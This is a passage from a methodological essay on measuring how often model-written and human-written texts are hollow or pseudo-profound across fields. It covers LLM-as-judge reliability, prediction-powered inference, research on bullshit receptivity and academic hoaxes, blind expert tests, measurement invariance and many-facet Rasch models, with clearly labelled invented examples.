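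The judge's scores for faithfulness varied more, but they favoured closeness to the wording over insight. One model inferred that a speaker who said "Right, right, oh my god, that's a lot" was astonished. People gave this inference 4.89 out of 5, while the judge gave it 2 because the speaker had not said so explicitly. In another case, the judge gave 5 to an interpretation that people rated 2.22. The judge and people ranked the same two of the five models worst, although one of these was fairly easy to eliminate because it often stopped in the middle of a sentence. Given this agreement, Han and colleagues recommend such judges for eliminating weak models rather than for final decisions.

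Research proposals test whether a judge can recognize substance when both options are well written. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, used 92 pairs of AI safety proposals on which experienced researchers had a strong preference. They estimate that another researcher would agree with the preferred choice 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, with a margin of error of about 10 points. Most others were near chance, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, although both were among the strongest on general tests of AI agents.

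Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If those 74 are among the 92 pairs, it was right on only about 4 of the remaining 18, where both proposals answered the same question. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that, on such pairs, models give too much weight to how well a proposal answers the question. A hollow answer can stay closely on topic, so a study of pseudo-profundity should check its judge for the same bias.

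### Choosing and validating a judge

These failures don't rule out model judges, but researchers have to measure a model judge's error rates in each field, as they would a human judge's, on a random sample of expert-labeled passages. Any examples used to write the judge's instructions or choose its settings should come from a separate set. If the judge flags 40 of 50 hollow passages, its true positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from 67% to 89%, so a few dozen labels per field are not enough to correct precisely for its errors.

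The judge should not rate text written by its own family of models. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* cites earlier evidence that models favor their own writing, and ChatGPT-4o showed a similar preference in the study of elaborated ideas. *Machine Bullshit* used o3-mini to judge answers by several models, including o3-mini itself. Han and colleagues avoided this problem because the five models that Claude judged all came from other families. Self-preference distorts a comparison of fields most when the judge's family wrote a larger share of the texts in one field than in another.

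### Combining a few expert labels with many automatic ones

Prediction-powered inference is a statistical method that uses a small set of expert labels to correct a large set of automatic ones. Suppose a judge labels *N* passages, with *f* = 1 for hollow and *f* = 0 for sound. Experts label a separate random sample of *n* passages from the same collection, giving each a label *y*, and the judge labels these too. The estimated hollow rate is

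*p* = (1/*N*) Σ *f*ᵢ + (1/*n*) Σ (*y*ⱼ − *f*ⱼ)

The first sum runs over the large set and the second over the experts' sample. The first term is the judge's own rate. The second is the average difference between the experts' labels and the judge's, which is negative if the judge flags too much. The 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(Var(*f*)/*N* + Var(*y* − *f*)/*n*)

In this invented example, experts label 200 philosophy passages and find 40 hollow. One judge catches 36 of the 40 and mistakenly flags 8 of the 160 sound passages. A weaker judge catches 32 and mistakenly flags 28. Each judge also labels another 5,000 passages.

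| Method | Estimated hollow rate | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Experts alone | 20% | 5.5 points |
| Better judge, uncorrected | 24% | 1.2 points |
| Weaker judge, uncorrected | 32% | 1.3 points |
| Better judge, corrected | 22% | 3.6 points |
| Weaker judge, corrected | 22% | 5.9 points |

Without correction, both judges give rates that are too high, with small margins of error. The correction brings both rates to 22%. With the better judge, the 200 expert labels are about as informative as 480 would be alone. The weaker judge makes so many mistakes that its corrected estimate is less precise than one based on the expert labels alone.

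A weight λ prevents a weak judge from making the estimate worse. If *E* is the experts' rate, *J* is the judge's rate on the large set and *J*ₛ is its rate on the experts' sample, then

*p* = *E* + λ(*J* − *J*ₛ)

Setting λ = 1 gives the original formula, and setting λ = 0 leaves out the judge's labels. The best value of λ depends on how closely the judge's labels follow the experts'. For the weaker judge, the best value is about 0.46, which gives an estimate of 21% with a margin of 4.7 points, slightly narrower than the margin from the experts' labels alone.

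Unlike the Rogan–Gladen formula, this method doesn't require the judge's error rates in advance. It needs a new expert sample in every field, because a correction estimated in mathematics doesn't measure the judge's errors in philosophy. If the rates in two fields each have a margin of error of 3.6 points, the difference between them has a margin of about 5.1.

The formula also assumes that the experts' labels are correct, so any error the experts share remains in the corrected rate, no matter how many passages the judge reads.

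## When a field's normal style is mistaken for emptiness

Judges are especially likely to make the same error when they react to a field's style. Outsiders can mistake the field's normal style for emptiness, which raises the field's hollow rate, while insiders can mistake it for content, which lowers the rate.

### What outsiders misread

A mathematician may write "by the Bolzano–Weierstrass theorem, pass to a convergent subsequence" and move on. Citing the theorem justifies the step because the theorem has already been proved, but an outsider may think the phrase no better than "they must accumulate" in the invented proof, since neither spells out a reason. The invented proof was supposed to establish Bolzano–Weierstrass itself, so citing the theorem there would be circular.

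In code, outsiders mistake boilerplate for padding. A framework may require every plug-in to define `open`, `write` and `close`, even if a plug-in has nothing to open or close. The programmer then writes two functions that do nothing, because the plug-in won't load without them.

Philosophers use "the mental supervenes on the physical" to mean that two situations cannot differ mentally without also differing physically, though it may sound like a string of buzzwords. Swapping the nouns makes the sentence false, because it would then mean that every physical difference brings a mental one, and moving a pebble on the moon changes nobody's mental state. The substitution test therefore works here only if the judge knows what "supervenes" means.

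"Back up your files" and a surgical checklist's reminder to confirm the patient's name are useful even though they tell people nothing new. A vet may tell a grieving owner "You did all you could" to comfort them. None of these remarks seems deep, so none is pseudo-profound, but a judge who scored only how much they tell the listener would label them all pseudo-profound.

Fields also differ in what they consider good work. For *How Professors Think* (2009), the sociologist Michèle Lamont interviewed members and organizers of panels that award research funding in the humanities and social sciences. Economists tended to think that any competent person could see a proposal's quality. Historians largely agreed on what good craftsmanship was, while literary scholars were divided over whether shared standards were possible. Philosophers often believed that only philosophers could judge their work.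 When judging originality, humanities scholars mostly looked for a new approach, while social scientists more often looked for a new method.

Lamont found that panelists tried to judge each proposal by its own discipline's standards, so a 5 for originality may not mean the same thing in two different disciplines. The panels she studied judged research plans and did not cover mathematics or programming, where the differences could be larger or smaller.

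### Meaning in a random sentence

Dalton (2016), in *Bullshit for you; transcendence for me*, objected that Pennycook and colleagues had decided in advance that their random sentences were empty. He read "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena" to a friend who had studied Tibetan Buddhism for more than a decade. She found it interesting and kept thinking about it after he told her that a computer had written it. Dalton explains that in Buddhism "phenomena" include the passing thoughts and emotions that distract the mind, and that contemplating wholeness can quiet them. He compares such sentences to Zen koans, which are meant to bring insight by puzzling people. But he got nothing from a sentence about "the quantum soup", and he could not suggest a literal meaning for "Hidden meaning transforms unparalleled abstract beauty".

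Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues (2016), in *It's still bullshit*, replied that bullshit depends on how someone produces a statement, not on how readers interpret it. They had expected some people to find meaning in the sentences. They also tested whether thoughtful readers might be better at constructing such meanings. If so, the link between better reasoning and lower ratings should be weaker for sentences that are easier to find meaning in. They compared the five sentences that received the highest profundity ratings in their second study with the five that received the lowest. Better reasoners gave lower ratings to both sets, but the correlation was stronger for the more profound-seeming set (−.36 against −.23).

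This is good evidence against the idea that clever readers are more impressed by nonsense in a survey, but weaker evidence against Dalton, who described what happens after minutes or days of contemplation. The argument from how the sentences were produced also doesn't help calculate a hollow rate, which depends only on the text.

A better reply would be to run the clarification test by asking several Buddhists, separately, to explain both the original and a rearranged version, such as "Phenomena quiet infinite wholeness". If their explanations agree for the original but not for the rearranged version, the original conveys something to them. If they explain both equally well, they are probably supplying the meaning themselves.

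### Random titles for abstract art

Turpin, Walker and colleagues (2019), in *Bullshit makes the art grow profounder*, asked students to rate the profundity of abstract images from 1 to 5. Some images had titles that a program had assembled from words common in the art world, such as "Evolving Model of Dreams". Others had plain titles, such as "Objects in Tint", or none. In one experiment, 200 students rated 71 works from the Museum of Modern Art's website and 71 images that a research assistant had made with partly random drawing tools:

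| Images | Random title | Plain title | No title |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artists' works | 2.99 | 2.70 | 2.76 |
| Computer-generated images | 2.34 | 2.06 | 2.05 |

The random titles raised the average rating by 0.2 to 0.3 points compared with no title, while plain titles made no significant difference. The students also rated the artists' untitled works 0.7 points above the untitled computer images, so they were not responding only to titles.

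Turpin and colleagues then studied "International Art English", a nickname for the prose of gallery texts and art essays. It often uses abstract nouns like "potentiality" and spatial metaphors that are hard to picture. Another 200 students rated 30 real examples and 30 random New Age sentences. Ratings of the two sets correlated at .69, but ratings of the art sentences and of motivational quotations correlated at only .03. Turpin and colleagues take this as some evidence that bullshit is widespread in abstract art.

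The correlation could equally come from a shared style. A research assistant chose the art sentences for having at least one typical feature of International Art English, and Turpin and colleagues note that random New Age sentences share some of these features. The students may also have had little besides style to judge by. For example, "Left adjoints preserve colimits" is a theorem in category theory, a branch of mathematics, while "Colimits preserve left adjoints" is meaningless. Most students' ratings of these two sentences would probably correlate strongly too, but that would not make the theorem empty.

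Students in the study who were worse at separating quotations from nonsense also gave the art sentences higher ratings (a correlation of −.59). This correlation adds no evidence, because the measure of separation is the rating of quotations minus the rating of nonsense, so the −.59 follows arithmetically from the other two correlations and the spread of the ratings.

Turpin and colleagues did not test art experts. A study could do so by removing the names from gallery texts and asking art historians to match each text to the work it describes. If they did much better than chance, the texts would have to contain information about the works.

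### Obscurity and the guru effect

In *Fashionable Nonsense* (1998), the physicists Alan Sokal and Jean Bricmont collected passages in which well-known French thinkers misused mathematics and physics. In one, the psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan equates the erectile organ with the square root of −1. Sokal and Bricmont did not claim to judge the rest of these thinkers' work.

Buekens and Boudry (2014), in *The Dark Side of the Loon*, make a broader case against Lacan's theory. They list interpretations of his concept of "the Other", including society, the law, the mother, a person's own body and the simulated world of the film *The Matrix*, and find nothing that unites them. Some followers reply that Lacan writes obscurely to imitate the obscurity of the unconscious. Buekens and Boudry point out that this defense persuades only people who already accept his theory of the unconscious. They also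 suggest that readers don't give up because, after years of looking for a hidden meaning, they are reluctant to conclude that there never was one.

Defenders of difficult prose have better arguments than that one. In a 1999 newspaper essay, the philosopher Judith Butler argued that common sense can make unjust arrangements seem natural, so questioning it may require unfamiliar language. Philosophy Now's *Obscurantism and The Language of Excess* compares obscurity to a half-drawn curtain in a Rembrandt painting, which makes viewers wonder what is behind it. Butler's argument can be tested by asking readers who have learned the unfamiliar language to explain what it lets them say. The curtain comparison can't be tested this way, because obscure writing can make readers curious even if there is no idea behind it.

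Buekens and Boudry accept that a writer can be difficult without being obscure, and give the philosopher Donald Davidson as an example. They add that very clear prose can also hide a lack of arguments. A measure that penalized only obscurity would therefore miss some hollow writing in fields that value a plain style.

In *The Guru Effect*, Sperber explains how obscurity can increase an author's reputation. Readers expect what a trusted author says to be worth the effort of understanding. When they can't follow the text, they may conclude that the idea is deep. Their admiration then gives other people a reason to trust the author, and appreciation can grow far beyond what anyone has understood.

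Suppose ten members of a seminar are all baffled by a passage from a famous author's book. The first to speak calls it rich because of the author's fame. The second takes that as a sign that the passage makes sense and agrees, and the others follow in the same way. A researcher would record ten favorable opinions, but they would all depend on the first speaker's guess.

Trusting an author is often reasonable. Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026) argues that readers have limited time and expertise, so knowing that a human philosopher wrote a text is some evidence that it deserves attention. But a study of hollowness must test whether a text deserves its reputation, so it should hide the author's name and collect each rating before the raters discuss the text.

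### Hoaxes as measurements

People often cite successful hoaxes as evidence that a field cannot recognize nonsense. The best-known cases differ greatly in what their authors submitted and where:

| Case | Submissions | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Sokal, 1996 | One article of deliberate nonsense about quantum gravity, to the cultural-studies journal *Social Text* | The editors published it without asking a physicist to review it |
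| Bogdanov affair, 2001–2002 | Papers on the origin of the universe by the television presenters Igor and Grichka Bogdanov | Several physics journals published them |
| SCIgen, 2005 | Two computer-science papers from a random text generator, to one conference | The conference accepted one without review and rejected the other |
| Mathgen, 2012 | One randomly generated paper, to *Advances in Pure Mathematics* | The journal accepted it subject to revisions, but its creator declined to pay the fee |
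| "Grievance studies", 2017–2018 | Twenty papers, mostly to journals of gender studies and related fields | Journals had accepted seven and rejected six when the press exposed the project |

The Bogdanovs always said their papers were serious. Physicists who heard about the papers in 2002 argued over whether they were a hoax, which suggests that even specialists could not immediately tell. The Mathgen referee asked for more detail on propositions whose proofs read "This is obvious" and "This is clear", but recommended the paper anyway.

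None of these cases shows how often a field accepts nonsense. Four of the five involve only a handful of papers, and hoaxes that fail rarely become famous. The hoaxers also chose their targets, and a journal that charges authors may accept almost anything. Some of the grievance-studies papers reported invented data, which referees usually cannot check. The sociologist Mikko Lagerspetz later analysed that project and found that papers with supposed data did better and that more influential journals were more likely to reject the hoaxes. *A Sokal-style hoax by an anti-religious philosopher* (Why Evolution Is True, 2012) describes a hoax by Maarten Boudry, who is also a critic of Lacan's obscurity.

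To compare fields, researchers would need matched submissions. They could take sound papers from several fields, remove the content from half of them in the same way, and send all of them to journals of similar standing. Including intact papers would show how well each journal tells the two kinds apart. A journal that accepts 35% of emptied papers and 40% of intact ones barely distinguishes them, while one that accepts 35% and 90% does so much better.

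Twenty papers per field would still be too few. If 7 of 20 emptied papers were accepted in one field and 3 of 20 in another, the difference would be 20 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 26 points.

### Blind tests with insiders

The fairest test of a field's style is whether insiders can tell genuine passages from scrambled or imitated ones without knowing the source. Insiders know the technical terms, which outsiders may not, and unlike a hoax, the test yields error rates that researchers can compare.

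The best-known experiment of this kind in philosophy is *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher*, which used GPT-3, a model several generations old. *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023) describes how researchers trained GPT-3 further on the works of Daniel Dennett, then put ten philosophical questions to both the model and Dennett himself. Participants saw his answer to each question among four from the model and tried to pick it out, so guessing would succeed 20% of the time:

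| Participants | Number | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Experts on Dennett | 25 | 51% |
| Readers of philosophy blogs | 302 | 48% |
| Ordinary research participants | 98 | Near 20% |

The researchers had expected the experts to reach 80%. On two of the questions, the experts chose one of the model's answers more often than Dennett's.

The experiment tested whether experts could identify the author, not how much substance the answers had. Their mistakes therefore do not show that Dennett's writing is empty. A model trained on his books may produce a sound argument that he could have made, and an expert who attributes it to him has not been fooled by nonsense. Correct identifications are also hard to interpret, because the experts may have recognized his style.

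Later tests with newer models have the same limitation. In *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (2026), four expert reviewers correctly identified 79% of AI-written research proposals and 72% of human ones. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a review of blind tests, includes one in which 63 university lecturers correctly identified 57% of AI-written academic excerpts and 64% of human ones. d′, which allows for the different test formats, is about 1.4 for the physicists, 1.05 for the Dennett experts and 0.5 for the lecturers. The same review lists a study in which mental-health clinicians could not tell AI-written psychological advice from an expert's.

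Two AI models also judged the physics proposals and identified every author correctly. This doesn't show that they can judge physics, because they probably relied on regularities in the writing that have little to do with whether a proposal is any good.

Meng, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Can Intelligent User Interfaces Engage in Philosophical Discussions?*, asked about quality instead. Each year from 2023 to 2025, a group that began with 16 philosophy scholars and students rated anonymous answers to philosophical questions from 1 to 5. Philosophers with doctorates had written some, and that year's version of GPT had written the others:

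| Year | Model | Model's average | Philosophers' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-3.5 | 2.85 | 3.45 |
| 2024 | GPT-4 | 3.75 | 3.82 |
| 2025 | GPT-4.5 | 4.35 | 3.91 |

In 2025 the model also scored higher for philosophical depth (4.1 versus 3.7) and originality (3.8 versus 3.6). Yet in interviews that year, members of the same group said AI lacked real philosophical thought. One called it a master of "philosophy soup", meaning soothing words that leave a problem's premises unquestioned.

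The raters may have underrated the model in the interviews because of prejudice, or overrated its answers because they mistook fluent prose for depth. Nobody checked the answers for content, so the ratings cannot show which explanation is right. The comparison was also uneven, because each of the 11 philosophers answered one randomly chosen question while the model answered them all. Meng and colleagues report no significance tests for the scores.

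In a blind Stanford experiment described in University of Copenhagen's *Law Professors prefer AI* (2026), sixteen law professors also rated AI answers to contract questions above their colleagues' answers. The *AI Philosophy Competition*, which closed to entries in October 2026, will provide expert opinions on longer work, but its rules require every essay to be mainly AI-generated, so it has no human essays for comparison.

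### Taste without content

Insiders could pass a blind test by recognizing a style they all like. In Mornington Crescent, a game on a British radio comedy show, players take turns naming London stations as if following elaborate rules, but there are none. Regular listeners could probably still tell a transcript of a good game from a random list of stations, because they know how skilled players build suspense.

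To separate taste from content, a researcher could prepare each passage in four versions, either intact or emptied and either in the field's usual style or in plain words. These are invented shares of passages that insiders in two fields call sound:

| Version | Field A | Field B |
|---|---|---|
| Intact, usual style | 80% | 80% |
| Emptied, usual style | 75% | 25% |
| Intact, plain style | 30% | 70% |
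| Emptied, plain style | 20% | 15% |

Insiders in both fields accept 80% of the genuine texts. But in field A, removing the content lowers acceptance by only 5 to 10 points, while changing the style lowers it by about 50. In field B, content matters far more. Readers' written reasons would help explain such results. Chakrabarty and colleagues required them in their comparison of human and machine prose, and excluded readers who spent less than 30 seconds on a comparison or used AI to write their reasons.

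Field A's result would be ambiguous, though. Its insiders may be unable to tell that the content is gone, or the originals may have had little content to remove. Or the researcher may have failed to remove it, especially if they don't know the field well.

A further check is to ask insiders, working separately, to apply a passage to a new case and see whether their answers agree. Suppose philosophers who have read Reid's objection to Locke learn that a follower of Locke requires only a chain of overlapping memories. The general remembers being the officer, who remembered being the boy, so the general counts as the same person as the boy. Nearly all the philosophers would agree that the objection no longer works. If asked whether a newborn has a self according to "We do not have a self; we are had by the having", they would have to guess.

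Readers sometimes disagree about what good philosophy means, too. Buekens and Boudry mention that scholars have reconstructed W. V. Quine's arguments about translation in inconsistent ways, although hardly anyone considers him an obscurantist. Insiders' disagreement about a text is therefore stronger evidence that it is empty when they agree much more closely about reference texts from the same field.

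## Putting four fields on one scale

Even if experts in each field can tell hollow passages from sound ones, a 3 for content from a mathematician may not mean the same as a 3 from a career counselor. Psychologists have the same problem when they compare test scores between countries or age groups, so they check for measurement invariance. Here, measurement invariance would mean that two passages with equal delivered content have the same chance of getting each possible score, whatever their fields.

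### Three steps to comparable scores

Suppose experts score passages on several criteria, such as "gives reasons" and "avoids repetition". A simple model of the score on one criterion is

score = ν + λξ + error

where ξ is the passage's delivered content. The loading λ is how much the score rises with each unit of content, and the intercept ν is the expected score when ξ is zero. Researchers test for invariance by adding one requirement at a time, in a sequence that *Measuring Cross-Cultural Supernatural Beliefs with Self- and Peer-Reports* sets out:

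| Step | What must match in every field | What researchers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which criteria belong together | Whether the scores have the same structure |
| Metric | The loadings, λ | Relationships, such as how strongly length goes with content |
| Scalar | The intercepts, ν | Average content |

Suppose λ is 0.5 in both mathematics and advice, but ν is 2 in mathematics and 1 in advice. A proof with a content of 6 would score 5 on average, and equally substantial advice would score 4. The one-point difference comes entirely from the intercepts. Subtracting the average score of each field's reference texts removes this difference, as in the corrected expert–lay gap. Comparing how far models fall short of people in each field therefore requires only the metric step, while comparing raw averages also requires the scalar step.

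Comparing hollow rates across fields also requires the random errors in the ratings to have the same spread in every field, because noisier ratings push more passages below the cutoff.

To test each step, researchers check whether the model fits the data noticeably worse after they add the requirement. *Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing* (2026) did this for a questionnaire given to students in science and technology and students in other subjects. The comparative fit index never changed by more than .002, within the usual limit of .01, so the researchers could compare the two groups' averages.

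The test can detect a criterion that behaves differently from the others, but not a panel that is uniformly harsh. If philosophers take one point off every criterion and the loadings are equal, the results will indicate that philosophy has less content and that the scale has no problem.

### When one criterion works differently

A criterion has differential item functioning (DIF) if passages with equal content, but from different fields, have different chances of meeting it. Take the criterion "states its assumptions". A proof usually meets it by copying the conditions from the theorem, which even a hollow proof can do. In advice, an assumption such as "if you have six months of savings" may be the most useful part of the answer. These invented percentages show the effect:

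| Delivered content | Proofs that state their assumptions | Advice that states its assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 80% | 5% |
| Medium | 85% | 25% |
| High | 90% | 60% |

Proofs meet the criterion more often than advice at every level of content, so the criterion would make proofs look more substantial than equally good advice. It is also much worse at separating high from low content in proofs. High-content proofs meet it 10 percentage points more often than low-content proofs, while the difference for advice is 55 points.

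A researcher could drop the criterion, estimate its difficulty separately in each field, or reword it. Rewording it as "Says when its conclusion would not hold" would give a proof less credit for copying. But finding the faulty criteria requires a standard to compare them with. King, Murray and colleagues (2004), in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, point out that a common method is inconsistent. It tests each question against the average of the others, assuming those are sound, and then tests the others against averages that include the first.

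### The many-facet Rasch model

The many-facet Rasch model estimates a text's quality, a rater's severity and a criterion's difficulty together. In the version described in the Council of Europe's *Reference Supplement to the Manual for Relating Language Examinations* (2009), adapted here to texts,

log(*P*ₖ / *P*ₖ₋₁) = θₙ − βᵢ − αⱼ − τₖ

*P*ₖ is the probability that rater *j* gives text *n* a score of *k* on criterion *i*. The other terms are the text's content θₙ, the criterion's difficulty βᵢ, the rater's severity αⱼ, and the threshold τₖ, which is the difficulty of scoring *k* rather than *k* − 1. All four are in logits, the units of log-odds.

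Suppose a text has a content of 1, and the criterion and threshold are both 0. Given that the score is either 3 or 4, a rater with a severity of 0 has a 73% chance of giving a 4, while a rater with a severity of 2 has a 27% chance.

Differences in severity can be large. In the Council of Europe's example, a German writing exam with 18 raters, the raters' severities spanned 4.64 logits despite extensive training, almost a third of the range of the examinees' abilities. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, studied reviewers of an AI system that interviews job applicants. Two reviewers of the same batches differed by 0.79 standard deviations, more than the system's estimated improvement of 0.53 over five months. When the stricter reviewer joined, the raw scores leveled off and hid the improvement.

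The model can also reveal problems that agreement statistics miss. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, had nine language models rate social media comments for hate speech. The language models agreed well on the item about violence (Krippendorff's alpha was .758), but its thresholds were out of order, so a higher answer did not reliably indicate a more hateful comment.

The models' severity also depended on which group a comment targeted. Sachdeva and Boudol estimated 126 adjustments to the models' severity for different target groups, and 82 were statistically significant. All nine models flagged comments about Muslims more readily than their general severity predicted. A model judge could likewise be stricter about philosophy than about code.

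### Why separate panels cannot be compared

If mathematicians rate only mathematics and philosophers rate only philosophy, the model cannot separate the raters' severity from the content of the texts. These two invented explanations predict exactly the same ratings:

| | Content of mathematics | Severity of mathematicians | Content of philosophy | Severity of philosophers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy has less content | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
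| Philosophers are stricter | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The ratings depend on θ − α, which is 1 for mathematics and 0 for philosophy in both rows. Adding the same number to the content of every philosophy text and to the severity of every philosopher leaves the predictions unchanged. Collecting more ratings or using the same rubric in both fields doesn't resolve this ambiguity.

JALT, an association of language teachers in Japan, describes a speech contest with this fault. Nine teachers judged 51 students in three rooms, with a separate panel of three teachers in each. The analysis software, Facets, warned that the data might consist of three disconnected subsets. According to *Subset connectedness*, a Winsteps help page for Facets, the program still prints a solution in such cases, but it is only one of infinitely many equally good ones.

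Even a modest difference in severity could matter. If an average rater has a 15% chance of calling a passage hollow, a rater who is 0.89 logits stricter has a 30% chance. Rater severities in the German exam had a standard deviation of about 1.4 logits. If a researcher drew two panels of six from raters like these, the difference between the panels' average severities would have a standard deviation of about 0.8 logits, so chance alone could easily produce a gap of 0.89 logits.

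### Ways to connect the panels

One remedy is to include raters trained in two fields. A logician could rate both proofs and philosophy, and a mathematician who programs could rate both proofs and code. A few such raters can connect a whole study. In the German exam, one rater connected three otherwise separate groups by reading two of the essays rated by each of the other 17 raters.

This remedy assumes that each person is equally strict in both fields. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) warns that constant severity may be unrealistic, and a logician might well judge a proof more strictly than an essay. The links between fields may also be imprecise. If mathematics connects to advice only through code and philosophy, and each of the three links has an independent standard error of 0.3 logits, the standard error for the whole chain is 0.52 logits. *Agent Evaluation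 Reliability* (2026), which concerns rankings of AI systems, also distinguishes a connected design from one with enough data for a precise estimate.

Another option is to have every panel rate the same anchor texts, such as Reid's argument against Locke and a short proof that anyone with some training can follow. If the philosophers score them half a logit lower on average than the mathematicians do, the researcher treats the philosophers as half a logit stricter. This assumes that raters are as strict with the anchors as with work in their own field, but a mathematician who is strict with proofs may be more lenient with philosophy.

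Instead of collecting new ratings, researchers can also assume that either the groups of raters or the groups being rated are equal on average, as the Winsteps documentation suggests. If they assume the panels are equally strict, they attribute the entire gap between fields to the texts. They attribute it all to the panels if they assume the texts are equal, but this rules out the difference the study is trying to measure.

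King and colleagues developed another method for surveys, called anchoring vignettes. They asked 430 people in China and 551 in Mexico how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them. The Chinese respondents reported more say, although Mexican voters had recently removed a ruling party in a free election. Respondents also rated several imaginary people on the same scale, including a man who cannot vote and "suffers in silence" without clean water. About 40% of the Chinese respondents placed themselves below him. When King and colleagues scored each respondent's answer by its position among that respondent's vignette ratings, the order of the countries reversed.

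To adapt the method to texts, a researcher could write three short descriptions of answers:

- Low: the answer repeats the question in other words.
- Middle: the answer gives one relevant reason but avoids the main difficulty.
- High: the answer resolves the main difficulty.

A text gets a 1 if its rating is below the rater's rating of the low vignette, a 2 if the two are equal, a 3 if it falls between the low and middle vignettes, and so on up to 7. In this invented case, the order of two texts reverses:

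| Rater | Low | Middle | High | Text | Recoded text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematician | 3 | 5 | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Philosopher | 1 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 4 |

Vignettes rely on two assumptions. The first, which King and colleagues call response consistency, is that a rater uses the scale the same way for descriptions and real texts. It fails if a mathematician forgives a gap mentioned in a one-line description but not the same gap in a real proof. The second, vignette equivalence, is that all raters understand a description the same way. It fails if "the main difficulty" suggests a missing lemma to a mathematician and a rival theory to a philosopher.

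These methods can fail for different reasons, so a study should use several. If two-field raters, anchor texts and vignettes all indicate that philosophers are about half a logit stricter, that estimate is much more credible than one from a single method.

### A protocol for comparing the fields

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that AI researchers often turn a broad idea into a test without first defining what they want to measure. They recommend making the definition a separate step, so that people can dispute it without having to understand the test. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 AI benchmarks. About 78% defined what they measured, but almost half of those definitions were contested, and only 16% of the benchmarks used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results.

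A study of hollow rates could avoid these weaknesses as follows:

1. Before collecting any texts, fix the definition, the unit, the thresholds and the main comparison. For example, a whole answer could count as hollow if its apparent depth is above the bottom quarter of its field's reference texts and its content falls below the middle vignette.
2. Draw prompts at random from real requests in each field, and match them for the length of the answer and the time a competent person would need. Equal time is only a rough guide to equal difficulty, so the study should publish the prompts.
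3. Have competent people answer the same prompts within the same limits. Their answers are the reference texts.
4. Remove names, standardize the formatting, and mix the texts with intact and emptied passages. Don't tell the raters how many there are of each.
5. Have one panel of lay readers rate apparent depth in all four fields, before they see any expert opinion. Have experts rate delivered content, and use two-field raters, anchor texts and vignettes to connect their panels.
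6. Ask the experts whether each answer contains a hollow part and, as a separate question, how much of the answer depends on it.
7. Use the emptied and intact passages to measure each panel's error rates, and correct the hollow rates with the Rogan–Gladen formula.
8. Check every criterion for DIF, and report how the results change with other thresholds and other estimates of severity.

Step 6 separates presence from severity because fields may differ in only one of them. Good career advice may open with an empty but harmless sentence, while a proof may be empty at the one step that matters. A single combined score could make a field with many trivial faults look the same as one with a few fatal ones.

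### One set of rates, three rankings

Suppose the protocol produces these invented hollow rates, after correction for the judges' errors:

| Field | Model | Reference texts | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 8% | 1% | 7 points | 8.0 |
| Code | 15% | 6% | 9 points | 2.5 |
| Philosophy | 30% | 20% | 10 points | 1.5 |
| Advice | 45% | 40% | 5 points | 1.1 |

Advice has the highest raw rate, philosophy the largest difference and mathematics the largest ratio. The raw rate measures how likely a model's answer in a given field is to be hollow, so a reader deciding which answers to check first would start with advice.

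The difference is more useful to someone deciding whether to replace human answers with a model's. For every 100 answers, the switch would add ten hollow ones in philosophy but only five in advice, where people already write many hollow answers.

The ratio measures how far the model departs from a field's usual standard. Hollow proofs are eight times as common from the model as from people, which could matter to a journal whose referees rarely see them. But the ranking by ratio depends on whether the researcher counts hollow answers or the rest. If they count answers that are not hollow, philosophy ranks above mathematics, because the share falls from 80% to 70% in philosophy, a relative drop of 12.5%, and from 99% to 92% in mathematics, a relative drop of 7%.

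The rankings also differ in how certain they are. With 400 model answers and 400 reference texts per field, sampling error alone would put the ratio for mathematics anywhere from about 3 to 22, because it depends on only four hollow reference proofs. The difference has a margin of error of 6 points in philosophy and 4 in code, so the study could not tell which field's difference is larger. Separating 10 points from 9 would take about 21,000 texts of each kind in each field. The raw rates for advice and philosophy, at 45% and 30%, would clearly differ if the panels are properly connected.

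Judges' uncorrected errors affect the three measures differently. If the mathematics judges miss half of all hollow proofs but never flag a sound one, the model's rate falls to 4% and the difference to 3.5 points, but the ratio stays at 8. If they catch every hollow proof but also flag 5% of the sound ones, the two rates become 12.6% and about 6%. The difference barely changes, but the ratio drops to 2.1.

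### Comparing only changes within a field

Some critics would reject all three rankings because they see rigor in a proof and insight in advice as different properties with no common scale. King and colleagues acknowledge that if a concept has completely different meanings in different cultures, no procedure, including their own, can make the measurements comparable. Psychologists face a milder version of this problem with intelligence tests. *WISC-V Measurement Invariance According to Sex and Age* notes that groups may need separate norms if a test does not work the same way for all of them.

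On this view, a researcher should compare only texts from the same field, for example by asking whether a new model writes less hollow philosophy than the old one. The same philosophers can rate both models, so there is no need to connect panels. But the raters still have to stay the same. Zhang and Esposito followed only one system, and a new reviewer still obscured its progress.

Indirect comparisons between fields are also hard to avoid. Suppose the hollow rate falls from 8% to 4% in mathematics and from 30% to 24% in philosophy. A researcher needs a common scale to say which field improved more, though not to say that both improved. The answer depends on the measure, because the rate fell by more percentage points in philosophy (6 versus 4) but by a larger proportion in mathematics (50% versus 20%).

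The critics are right that amounts of content have no common unit across fields, but their objection is weaker against a yes-or-no verdict on whether a text adds anything. A proof that only restates its theorem fails in recognizably the same way as advice that only restates the question, and judges in both fields can check for that failure.

Researchers also disagree about how closely scales must match. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, reports that the political scientist Christian Welzel rejects strict invariance as a requirement. Another researcher found that Welzel's index of values does not meet that requirement across countries.

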